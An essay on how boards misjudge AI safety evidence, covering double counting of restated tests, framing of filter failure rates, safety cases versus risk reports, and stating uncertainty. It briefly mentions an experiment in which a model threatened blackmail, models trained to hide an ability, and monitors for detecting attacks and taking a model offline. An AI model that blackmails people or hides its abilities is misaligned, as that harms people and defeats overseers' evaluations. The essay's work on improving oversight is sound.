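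Another possible explanation is that readers don't realise when experts are independent, since several economists could easily be using the same figures. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this in three experiments in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. In the first, they told some participants who saw several sources that the sources had used different data and methods. These participants were more convinced than those who saw one source repeated.

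*How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, an account from the researchers' university, UNSW, describes two further experiments, with 200 and 365 people, that used invented posts about election polls. Readers gave more weight to several polling companies that had clearly gathered their own data than to one company whose poll appeared in several posts, but they still did not fully discount the repetition. Only people who saw independent sources received the explanation in the first experiment, so it probably worked by raising their confidence. A director who has four documents about one test needs to become less confident, and that experiment provides little evidence about how to achieve this.

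Repetition eventually stops increasing people's confidence. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops, citing either the same expert each time or a new one. In the first experiment, with 132 people in the analysis, confidence rose about equally in both groups up to the fourth supporting post. After that, it levelled off for the repeated expert but kept rising for the different experts. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts opposing the crops, had a similar result.

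The researchers excluded people who badly misremembered which experts they had seen, so the results come mostly from readers who noticed the repetition. Both experiments also used a single topic on which few people have strong views. Even so, a director who has seen the same finding in four documents has little reason for reassurance, because after four appearances a repeated expert was still about as persuasive as four different experts.

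People differ a good deal in how much they consider whether sources are independent. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Connor Desai et al., 2025), 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims. Most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had used the same sources, but 23% consistently preferred independent agreement, which would be about two people on a board of eight.

### Correlation neglect

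Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, told participants exactly how their sources overlapped, which participants in the experiments so far had to guess. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, had to estimate an unknown number and earned more if they came close. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate and the average of A's and B's can work out B's.

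In one round, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averages these numbers gets 9.88, because A's 12 appears once alone and is also included in each of the other three. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Everyone had first passed a quiz on how the reports worked, but the two groups still differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, and tripling the payment for accuracy did not help.

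This design is closer to a real set of safety documents than pure repetition is, because a risk report or an auditor's letter often combines an old test with new evidence.

Enke and Zimmermann estimated how many of the 94 people who saw overlapping reports had corrected for the overlap. Using a statistical model with two types of participant, they estimated that 17% came close to the right answers and 83% belonged to a group that mostly ignored the overlap. With three types, the estimates were 14% close to the right answers, 17% in an erratic group that corrected for a little under half of the overlap on average, and 69% in a group that ignored most of it.

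That share would probably differ in other settings. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, the median participant scored 0.68 in the main version of the task, but 0.39 and 0.24 in two variants. People with better school grades and reasoning scores also made smaller errors.

Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one combined report, though that report happened to be the right answer. It returned when participants received four messages based on the same two computers. The median score fell to 0.02 when participants switched between overlapping and independent reports and had to keep track of which they were seeing. A hint to think carefully about how the reports were put together had a similar effect. This is encouraging for summary writers, who can point out an overlap much more easily than they can teach directors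 statistics.

Enke and Zimmermann also used more natural material: newspaper reports of forecasts for the German economy. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, and readers again showed signs of double counting. A board faces much the same problem when it receives a company's risk assessment and an outside review that relies partly on the same tests.

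### Familiar statements

Even a reader who knows that two documents share a source may find a claim more believable because she has read it twice. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and treat this ease as a sign of truth.

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed people news headlines, some of them several times, and then asked how true these and some new headlines seemed. In three experiments with 718 people, repetition increased belief by a similar amount whether the wording stayed the same or changed, and whether one person or several had shared the headline. Rewording a test result for each new document is therefore unlikely to prevent the effect. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible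 statements*, found that the effect applies to implausible statements as well as plausible ones, so a company cannot count on readers to resist it when a claim is doubtful.

Experiments on eyewitness testimony have had similar results. In *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence* (Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues, 2012), people watched a film of a theft and then read three witness reports containing some false details. False details that appeared in all three reports misled people more than those that appeared in only one, but whether the repeated details came from one witness or three made no significant difference.

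In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 267 students and a film of a bank robbery. Repetition again had an effect, but the number of witnesses did not. In case readers had overlooked the labels identifying each witness, they ran another version in which different actresses gave the testimony on video. The number of witnesses still had no effect.

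*The Consistency of Repeated Witness Testimony* (Foster, 2021) suggests that people see consistency when one witness repeats a claim and consensus when several witnesses make it, and take both as signs of accuracy. After a warning about reports that contained inconsistencies, readers lost confidence in claims repeated by a single witness, but not in claims made by several. A board can mistake four documents about one test for four witnesses, and a general warning about reliability might then have little effect.

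Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely held. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found this effect in six experiments, even when people knew that the same group member had expressed the opinion every time. A director who hears the safety lead repeat a conclusion at three meetings could come to see it as the staff's general view.

Familiarity and unnoticed overlap need different remedies. If a director hasn't noticed that three documents report the same test, or hasn't thought about what that implies, a note about the overlap can correct her mistake. But the conclusion will still be familiar to her, and the company can limit that only by repeating the conclusion less often.

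It is unclear how much familiarity affects a considered decision. The four articles about the bear were also repetitive, but they raised confidence by only 4 points when they relied on one witness, so familiarity alone probably explains little of the 13-point rise in the experiment on Japan's economy. In the headline studies, people also rated isolated statements, whereas a board might discuss a document for an hour. For boards, failing to notice overlap is probably a more serious problem than familiarity, and it is also easier to fix.

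### When a restatement adds information

A repeated result can deserve extra weight if the person repeating it has checked it or chosen it as the best evidence available. Some participants in the experiments may have assumed this. When Yousif and colleagues asked people directly, 33% thought agreement based on one source was as believable as agreement based on several, and 16% thought it was more believable.

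A small change to the worked example illustrates how much a check can add. Suppose the director thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company set up the March test wrongly, so that any model would have passed. A dangerous model would then pass 55% of the time and a harmless one about 96% of the time, so the reported pass lowers her estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 12.5%. If the auditor examines the records and establishes that the set-up was sound, the director's estimate should fall to 9.5%.

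This is a useful improvement, but further checks of the set-up could not lower her estimate below 9.5%, because even a sound test misses 40% of dangerous models. A second, independent test would lower it to about 4%. An auditor who only read the company's report would leave her estimate at 12.5%, however independent the firm was, because the auditor would have written the same letter if the set-up had been faulty.

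Readers may give a reviewer too much credit when they cannot tell what the reviewer did. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, showed people social media posts in which users gave an opinion and shared a news story about it. In two experiments, with 111 and 109 people, it made no difference whether four posts relied on one source or four. In a third, the users discussed the original source and made clear that it had shaped their opinion, and readers gave more weight to independent sources.

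An auditor's letter should therefore state the basis for its opinion, for example, "We read the company's report of the March test but did not rerun it." Readers can also allow, at least partly, for a bias that several sources share. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025, *How wise is the crowd*) ran six experiments with 1,197 British participants and found that people took agreement as a sign of accuracy, but less so when the informants were systematically biased.

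### Marking where each result comes from

A summary can prevent much of this double counting if it lists each original test once, puts every restatement beside the test it came from, and says what the tests share. Suppose that in April an outside evaluator also tested the invented model. The board paper could contain this table:

| Original test | Result | Restated in | What it shares with the other test |
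|---|---|---|---|
| A: hacking exercises, run by the company in March | Pass | System card; risk report; auditor's letter (the auditor did not rerun the test) | Many of the exercises, and the company's instructions to the model |
| B: hacking exercises, run by an outside evaluator in April | Pass | Risk report | Same as above |

The company could add a sentence underneath: "We expect test B to miss most of the dangerous models that test A missed." A director could then see that her estimate should be nearer 8% than 4%. Both tests may fail for the same reason if their shared instructions don't draw out the model's full ability. The safety team will seldom know the exact overlap, but it could estimate it roughly by running both tests on models it has trained to have the ability or to hide it.

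The closest test of such marking is an undergraduate thesis, *Examining the Impact of a Reasoning Aid* (Le Leu, 2021), in which 605 people judged 24 claims, each with six short posts arguing for or against it. Some participants also saw a diagram showing how many different people had written the posts and how varied their arguments were. Participants relied mostly on the number of posts when they had no diagram, but those who saw it also considered whether the posts came from different people and made different arguments.

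Participants first had to pass a short quiz on reading the diagram, and the claims covered everyday subjects such as school uniforms and avocados. The result makes provenance marking look promising, but a company would still need to check that its own directors understood the table.

A citation alone probably won't be enough, since many participants in the false-consensus experiments could identify the repeated expert and still gave the repetition too much weight. The board paper should also explain what the overlap means, for example, "The system card, the risk report and the auditor's letter all report test A, so they count as one result." Later documents can then refer to "test A" without repeating that the model is safe, which would also make the conclusion a little less familiar.

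## How framing changes the judgement of the same evidence

Framing means presenting the same facts in different terms. If a filter lets 2% of attacks through, a safety team can write in a board paper that 2% get through or that the filter blocks 98%. Both statements are accurate and each implies the other, but readers may judge the filter differently depending on which one they read.

Experiments on framing once seemed to contradict each other. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) explained much of the confusion by separating three tasks. In the first, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, both described as gains or both as losses. In the second, people judge a single thing described by a good or a bad attribute, such as minced beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". In the third, researchers try to persuade people to do something by stressing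 either the benefits of doing it or the harms of not doing it.

The filter is like the beef. But the author of a safety summary has other choices to make as well:

| What the author chooses | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | The filter blocks 98% of attacks | 2% of attacks get through |
| Relative or absolute change | The new filter halves successful attacks | The new filter cuts successful attacks from 2% to 1% |
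| Label or measurement | Hacking ability is below High | The model solved 47 of 100 tasks, and High starts at 50 |
| Question | Why is the model safe? | What could go wrong? |

Only the two wordings in the first row contain exactly the same information. "Halves" leaves out the starting rate, "below High" leaves out the score, and a different question changes what evidence people look for. A reader who reacts differently to the two wordings in any of the last three pairs is not necessarily making a mistake.

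### Success and failure rates

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 survive radiation, but only 22 are alive after five years. Radiation was the choice of 18% of participants who saw the numbers of survivors and 44% of those who saw the numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients.

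The size of the framing effect has varied widely in other experiments. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% preferred the certain option to a gamble when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but only 22% did when the same outcome was worded as "400 people will die". A replication in 36 samples, published in 2014, found an effect about half as large as the original (0.60 standard deviations against 1.13). In Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations.

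The evidence for framing effects is weaker when people judge one option without comparing it to a gamble. A 2011 Cochrane review of health messages found, across 11 low-quality studies, that describing an attribute positively or negatively made little or no difference to how persuasive the messages were. A director who reads "98% blocked" may therefore respond only slightly more favourably than one who reads "2% get through".

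The format of a failure rate can also change how readers judge it. In 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When told that similar patients had an estimated "20% chance" of committing violence, 21% of the clinicians refused, compared with 41% when told that an estimated 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. A board might similarly be more alarmed to read "20,000 of a million attempts get through" than "2% get through".

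That wording also adds information if the company expects a million attempts. Readers can infer little from a failure rate per attempt about how many attackers will succeed, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts by the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure could be lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Still, a board needs to know whether "98% blocked" means 98% of messages or 98% of people.

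Being good with numbers probably gives some protection against framing. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) reports that framing had a large effect on the choices of less numerate people, beyond any effect on how attractive they found each option. The choices of highly numerate people followed almost entirely from their ratings of the options. But wording still affected the doctors and forensic clinicians, who were skilled professionals making judgements in their own fields. There is little reason to expect a director's seniority to protect her better, particularly on a subject she doesn't know.

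### Stating risks negatively

Barrett, Fox and colleagues advise safety teams to use negative wording with executives, because positive wording may encourage risk-taking. They write that a risk with a 90% chance of not happening may seem smaller than one with a 10% chance of happening. They cite one medical source, on patients who are more willing to accept a drug when told it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects.

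Following this advice replaces one framing bias with another. In the lung cancer experiment, negative wording moved people away from surgery and towards the treatment with the lower five-year survival rate, so it did not simply make them more cautious about the risk of death. Similarly, a board might keep the worse of two filters if its briefing paper gave the failure rate of the proposed new filter but not of the one already in use.

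Listing failures first still has some merit. The company that writes the summary usually wants approval, so this order could offset its preference for flattering wording. Approving a dangerous model may also be a much worse error than delaying a safe one. But a board that wants to be cautious for that reason can accept less risk by setting a stricter limit, which everyone can see and debate, whereas negative wording adds an unknown amount of caution on top of that limit.

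A summary can avoid choosing between a success rate and a failure rate by giving both, as in "Of 10,000 attacks, the filter blocked 9,800 and let 200 through." Some experimental evidence supports this. In the disease problem, the certain outcome is described as either "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die", and each description leaves out the other part. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examined 81 variants of such problems, with samples of 906 and 521 people, and found that the usual effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions include the positive information, the negative information or both. Participants were choosing between options, so the result applies less directly to a single failure rate. Whichever number comes first might also still have more influence.

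A company could check this with its own directors, keeping the people who wrote the summary out of the feedback rounds, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues advise. A board of eight is too small to split into two groups, but each director could see both the positive and the negative versions. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) did this with 102 participants, showing them the two versions one week apart and measuring how far each person's answers differed. Directors might remember the first version, so the company would do better to describe invented systems with similar figures than to present the same real decision twice.

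### Relative and absolute changes

"The new filter halves successful attacks" sounds impressive whether the rate falls from 20% to 10% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. Over a million attempts, the first change would prevent 100,000 successful attacks and the second would prevent 100. Relative comparisons can also exaggerate a danger. A model that is "twice as likely" as its predecessor to help an attacker may have gone from one harmful answer in 100,000 to two.

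Another Cochrane review, by Elie Akl and colleagues in 2011, covered 35 studies of how to present medical risks. People rated the same benefit as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and more persuasive (by 0.66) when they saw the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute one. They understood the two formats about equally well. The participants included health professionals and consumers, but no study involved policymakers.

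This is fairly strong evidence that relative figures would make a safety measure look better to a board. Relative figures are useful to an engineer comparing two filters, who may care most about the proportion of attacks each one stops. To decide on release, the board also needs the starting rate and the number of attempts the company expects. If the company cannot estimate the number of attempts, it should say so in the summary, because then nobody knows how many successful attacks a 1% failure rate implies.

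### Threshold labels

A label such as "below High" shows a director how a result compares with a limit the company set in advance. This helps because a score of 47 out of 100 would mean little to her on its own. But a model that solved 20 tasks would get the same label, even though its score would leave far more room for error.

If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, a reader with no strong expectation beforehand should think there is about a 27% chance that a model that solved 47 would solve at least half of the full set. For a model that solved 20, the chance is negligible. The label also makes progress look sudden, because a rise from 20 to 47 between two versions doesn't change the summary, but a further rise to 51 moves the model into a new category.

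Medical research suggests that people respond to labels even when they also have the number. In a 2007 study by Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, women imagined receiving the results of a prenatal screening test. Adding a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a numerical risk changed how they perceived the risk more than the number alone did. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with AI capability levels, and a medical "positive" may have associations that a capability rating of "High" does not.

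A summary can put the measurement next to the label, such as "47 of 100 tasks; High starts at 50; the previous version solved 20." Labels that express a judgement also need a definition. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest defining "unacceptable risk" as more than a stated probability of losing a stated amount of money or number of lives. Without such a definition, two directors can agree that a risk is "acceptable" while having very different risks in mind.

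### Two experiments on descriptions of AI

Some critics worry about language that attributes human abilities to AI systems, such as "the model thinks" or "the model decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views. They gave American adults briefing packets of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from three published articles. Four packets covered either large language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer wording. For example, the human-like version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet contained unedited articles about severe risks from AI.

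Participants answered questions before and after reading, and 815 did well enough on a comprehension test to be included. The figures below are average changes on five-point scales.

| Packet | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plainer wording | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.16 | +0.10 |
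| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Severe risks | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Human-like wording made no meaningful difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under each of two hypotheses. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured "no difference" on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The results for confidence in safety testing were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

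The articles on severe risks lowered readers' average confidence in testing from 2.17 to 1.85 and their average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85. The data favoured no change in how responsible readers held users and developers for harm, or in their overall expectations about AI replacing human workers.

The fall in confidence in testing needs careful interpretation because participants answered different questions before and after reading. For instance, they were first asked how far testing can stop a system being hacked, and later how far it can prevent harmful uses. The questions changed in the same way for the other four groups, but their confidence rose. Relative to those groups, the severe-risk group's confidence fell by 0.45 to 0.59 points, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain the drop. The question about society was the same both times.

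These readers had learned new facts, including the results of an experiment in which a model threatened blackmail, so their change of view may have been reasonable updating. It doesn't show that alarming wording would have the same effect if the facts were held constant. The experiment also doesn't show that human-like wording is harmless in a safety summary. Writing "the model tried to deceive the tester" instead of "the model's answer was false" adds a claim about the model's aims. A safety team should decide whether to make that claim based on the evidence, whatever its effect on readers.

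*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) examines people's views of robots that work alongside humans, the kind RobotCorp makes. The 1,151 participants matched the German working population in age and gender. Each read one short, invented newspaper article that was either positive or negative about robots' effects on jobs, workers' autonomy or safety, and then rated such robots in general.

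| Rating out of 100 | After a positive article | After a negative article | Difference in standard deviations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61.4 | 55.8 | 0.3 |
| Benefits | 64.8 | 62.8 | 0.1 |
| Overall value | 60.0 | 56.8 | 0.2 |

Brauner and colleagues call the first measure "perceived risks", but higher scores evidently mean that people saw the robots as safer. All three differences are statistically significant but small. Participants reacted much more strongly to the articles themselves, rating the negative ones as far more frightening, so they had clearly noticed the tone.

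As in the severe-risk packet, the articles differed in their facts as well as their framing. One article predicted that robots would reduce severe injuries by 30%, and its counterpart predicted a 30% increase. People who believed these predictions had good reason to change their minds by more than a few points. The modest effect could mean that readers distrusted a brief article, or that they gave too little weight to what it reported. The effect provides almost no evidence on how they would react to two wordings of the same injury rate.

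Negative articles may also have changed how people combined risks and benefits. After reading one, participants who saw the robots as risky gave the benefits less weight in judging overall value, whereas people who read a positive article seemed to weigh risks and benefits separately. The evidence for this difference was only moderate (p = .023), but it suggests that directors may undervalue benefits when a discussion begins with dangers, and a board could watch for this.

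### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

The choice of question affects a safety case's authors as well as its readers. A safety team that has to explain why a model is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful results as signs of safety. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her objection is stronger because she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why the system is safe, and anyone who accepts that definition has already decided the document's conclusion.

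Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. In September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. His review concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

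Leveson's alternative is to require developers to follow a specific process. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), an email to a list for safety specialists, argues that this avoids confirmation bias because developers don't choose which information to give the regulator. That is plausible where engineers know which process makes a system safe. Frontier AI has no such established process, so a developer that followed every rule would still need to argue that the rules were sufficient.

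Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil and gas, accepts Leveson's point about bias. But in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replies that Britain and Australia deal with it by having a capable regulator challenge every offshore safety case. He also disputes her claim that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and found no source for it. He argues that the Nimrod had a seriously flawed kind of safety case and is a poor guide to the rest. His defence is persuasive for an industry with strong regulators, but less so for AI, where the regulator may receive only a summary or have nobody qualified to challenge it.

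In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a reply on the same email list, Peter Ladkin doubts that confirmation bias matters much to reviewers. He cites a study in which it played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies, and adds that the assessors he knows approach their work the same way with or without a safety case. This answers only part of the objection, because a reviewer who can spot a fallacy on the page may still not know which tests the author never thought to run.

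*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether a safety case's notation influences how authors structure its argument. Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, later cited this work as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, leads to confirmation bias.

In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) reports that his company, QNX, prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied outside auditors. For the 2018 case, the company instead asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, then tried to eliminate each argument. The engineers could object that a claim was wrong, that its evidence was wrong, or that the evidence did not support the claim even if both were right.

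The exercise uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX could fix some immediately, but made 13 formal requests to the certification body for time to correct others. One problem involved a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit code for review. Programmers said they followed the rule, and a random audit supported this. But when they were asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed it, some said that programmers did not always publish new results when they resubmitted corrected code. They had been uneasy about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

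This is the most useful evidence in the dispute, though it comes from one company's account of its own work. The company had no comparison group, and engineers reviewing a familiar product for the seventh time might have found new problems with any fresh method. Hobbs also acknowledges that some of the problems were trivial. But the programmers' answers directly show how a differently worded question can bring out information that people already have. An AI company could ask its evaluators, "Can you think of any run where the model did better than we reported?" as well as "Did we test the model properly?"

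QNX kept the old notation but asked the engineers to use it differently. This fits the view in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that better practice doesn't require new notations or tools.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues build the search for danger into the safety case. In their method, the top-level claim counts as supported only once the team has refuted each known defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. They want people from outside the company to help search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. A team can go further and write a countercase arguing that the top-level claim is false. These methods largely answer Leveson's objection in principle, although a team under pressure can still list weak defeaters that it knows it can refute.

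### Safety cases or risk reports

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes that companies instead publish reports that collect the important evidence for and against risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. These reports need not conclude how large the risk is. The post argues that writing a safety case pushes researchers to defend the model, and that the pressure is worse because a company would probably go ahead even if it couldn't make a good case.

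The post also considers a serious objection about the burden of proof. If the evidence is thin, partly because the company has not looked very hard, a safety case should fail, and the natural conclusion is that the company should stop. A risk report on the same evidence might truthfully state that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

The Redwood post agrees that the burden should be on developers, but predicts that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to stop anyone. It suggests that a company could still write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where it could be criticised. Outside experts with no financial interest would review the report and say whether the redactions hid important evidence.

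A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post doubted that calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case would have much effect. The reader argued that researchers who are reluctant to write about extreme dangers in one would probably be just as reluctant in the other. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company overlooked the contractor platforms where the biological weapons filters were off. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first Risk Report, found several kinds of risk missing and proposed a "Risks Not Considered" section to explain each omission.

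The title therefore probably matters less than two rules a board can set for either kind of document. The first is that its authors must look for reasons the model might be unsafe and report what they find, with help from people who don't need the release to go ahead. The second is about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A board that wants to keep the burden of proof on the company can decide in advance that "we found no evidence of danger" is not enough for approval unless the company also explains why its tests would have found any danger.

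## How to state uncertainty to a non-specialist

A company can search hard for danger, explain why its tests would have found any, and still be unsure how safe its model is. Its summary has to convey that uncertainty to people who cannot inspect the evidence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns a fact, number or hypothesis, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. Experts can often express direct uncertainty as a probability or a range, but they usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a rating such as "low quality".

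Criminal trials involve both direct and indirect uncertainty. A forensic expert may testify that one person in 10 million would match the DNA from a crime scene, which expresses direct uncertainty about where the DNA came from. There is indirect uncertainty about whether the database behind that figure was large and relevant enough, and whether someone contaminated the sample.

In the invented safety test, the system refused 388 of 400 requests, or 97%. If the 400 were a random sample of single-message requests, the true rate is probably between about 95% and 98%. That range accounts only for chance in which requests the testers sent. It would be just as narrow if half of real attackers spread their requests over several messages, which the testers never tried. A director who sees only "97% (95% to 98%)" may think the company knows the system's weaknesses much better than it does.

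### Why "low risk, low confidence" is easy to misread

Suppose a board paper describes the danger of a cyberattack as "low risk, low confidence". The safety team means that its best estimate is low but rests on poor evidence, so the risk could be much higher. One director might read "low" twice and feel doubly reassured. Another might take "low confidence" to mean that the team thinks the risk is high. "High risk, low confidence" could be worse, because a busy reader might take "low confidence" as permission to ignore the warning.

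Nobody appears to have tested these phrases on directors, but people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight American chatbot users designs in which the chatbot displayed its confidence, for example as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. The study included only eight people, aged 16 to 29, so it cannot show how common each reading is, but a company that prints "confidence: 85%" should say what the 85% refers to.

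Merging the two kinds of uncertainty into one scale also causes confusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it considers the evidence of a link equally strong for both. The category doesn't show how much cancer each one causes, and many people have misunderstood it.

Indirect uncertainty can also disappear when officials rewrite a document for a wider audience. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found no active weapons after the invasion. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, concluded that the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of its sources were not clear enough in the dossier, though it found no deliberate distortion. Nobody can know whether clearer warnings would have changed the decision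 to go to war.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A director can combine both kinds of uncertainty using a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They were interested in extreme risks, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy humanity. If a report puts such a risk at one in a billion, that is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader must also allow for a mistake in the argument:

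P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a company estimates a 0.1% chance that its model will contribute to a serious attack. A director thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case she would put the risk at 2%. Her overall estimate is:

0.1% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 = 0.195%

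This is about twice the headline risk, and slightly more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the company's estimate and the chance of a flaw, holding the risk given a flaw at 2%.

| Company's estimate | Overall risk: 5% chance of a flaw | Overall risk: 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.195% | 0.48% |
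| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.40% |

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes a risk estimate of 1%, but it accounts for most of the overall risk when the estimate is very small. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk only halves when the company lowers its estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. In an example by Ord and colleagues, a report estimates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

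Very strict safety limits are hard to meet because the safety argument itself may be flawed. If the risk would be 2% when the argument is flawed, a company can meet a limit of one in ten million only if the chance of a flaw is below one in 200,000. Published science is far less reliable than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety case written to a deadline by a company that wants to release its model is unlikely to be more reliable. The company would do better to lower the 2% by adding safeguards that still work if its main argument fails.

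The chance of a flaw in an argument is hard to estimate, but a reader can consider it in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the theory behind an argument, the model that applies the theory to a case, and the calculations. For a claim that an AI system cannot help attackers, the theory might be that attackers need certain skills, the model might be a set of hacking exercises meant to test those skills, and the calculation would be the scoring. Even simple steps can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

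The risk if the argument is flawed is usually even harder to estimate. One reasonable starting point is the risk the director would have assumed without seeing the argument, since a worthless argument should leave her estimate roughly unchanged. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so she should not treat a flaw as proof of danger.

When a company estimates that a risk is close to zero, doubt about its argument pushes the overall estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. For moderate risks, a mistake could just as easily mean that the company has overestimated the risk.

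No argument is certain, but a second argument can help a lot if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the second also has a 5% chance of being flawed, and either argument alone would justify the 0.1% estimate. The chance that both are flawed is then 0.25%, and the overall risk falls from 0.195% to about 0.105%. If the second argument is flawed in 80% of the cases where the first is, perhaps because both rely on the same tests, the overall risk falls only to 0.176%.

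### How confidence shrinks along an argument

An argument with many steps can be weak even when each step looks strong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through a small part of the cyber safety case template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitors must notice the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and someone must switch the model off within one more. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a claim that justifies relying on it. With a final claim that the three steps together are enough, the argument has seven parts.

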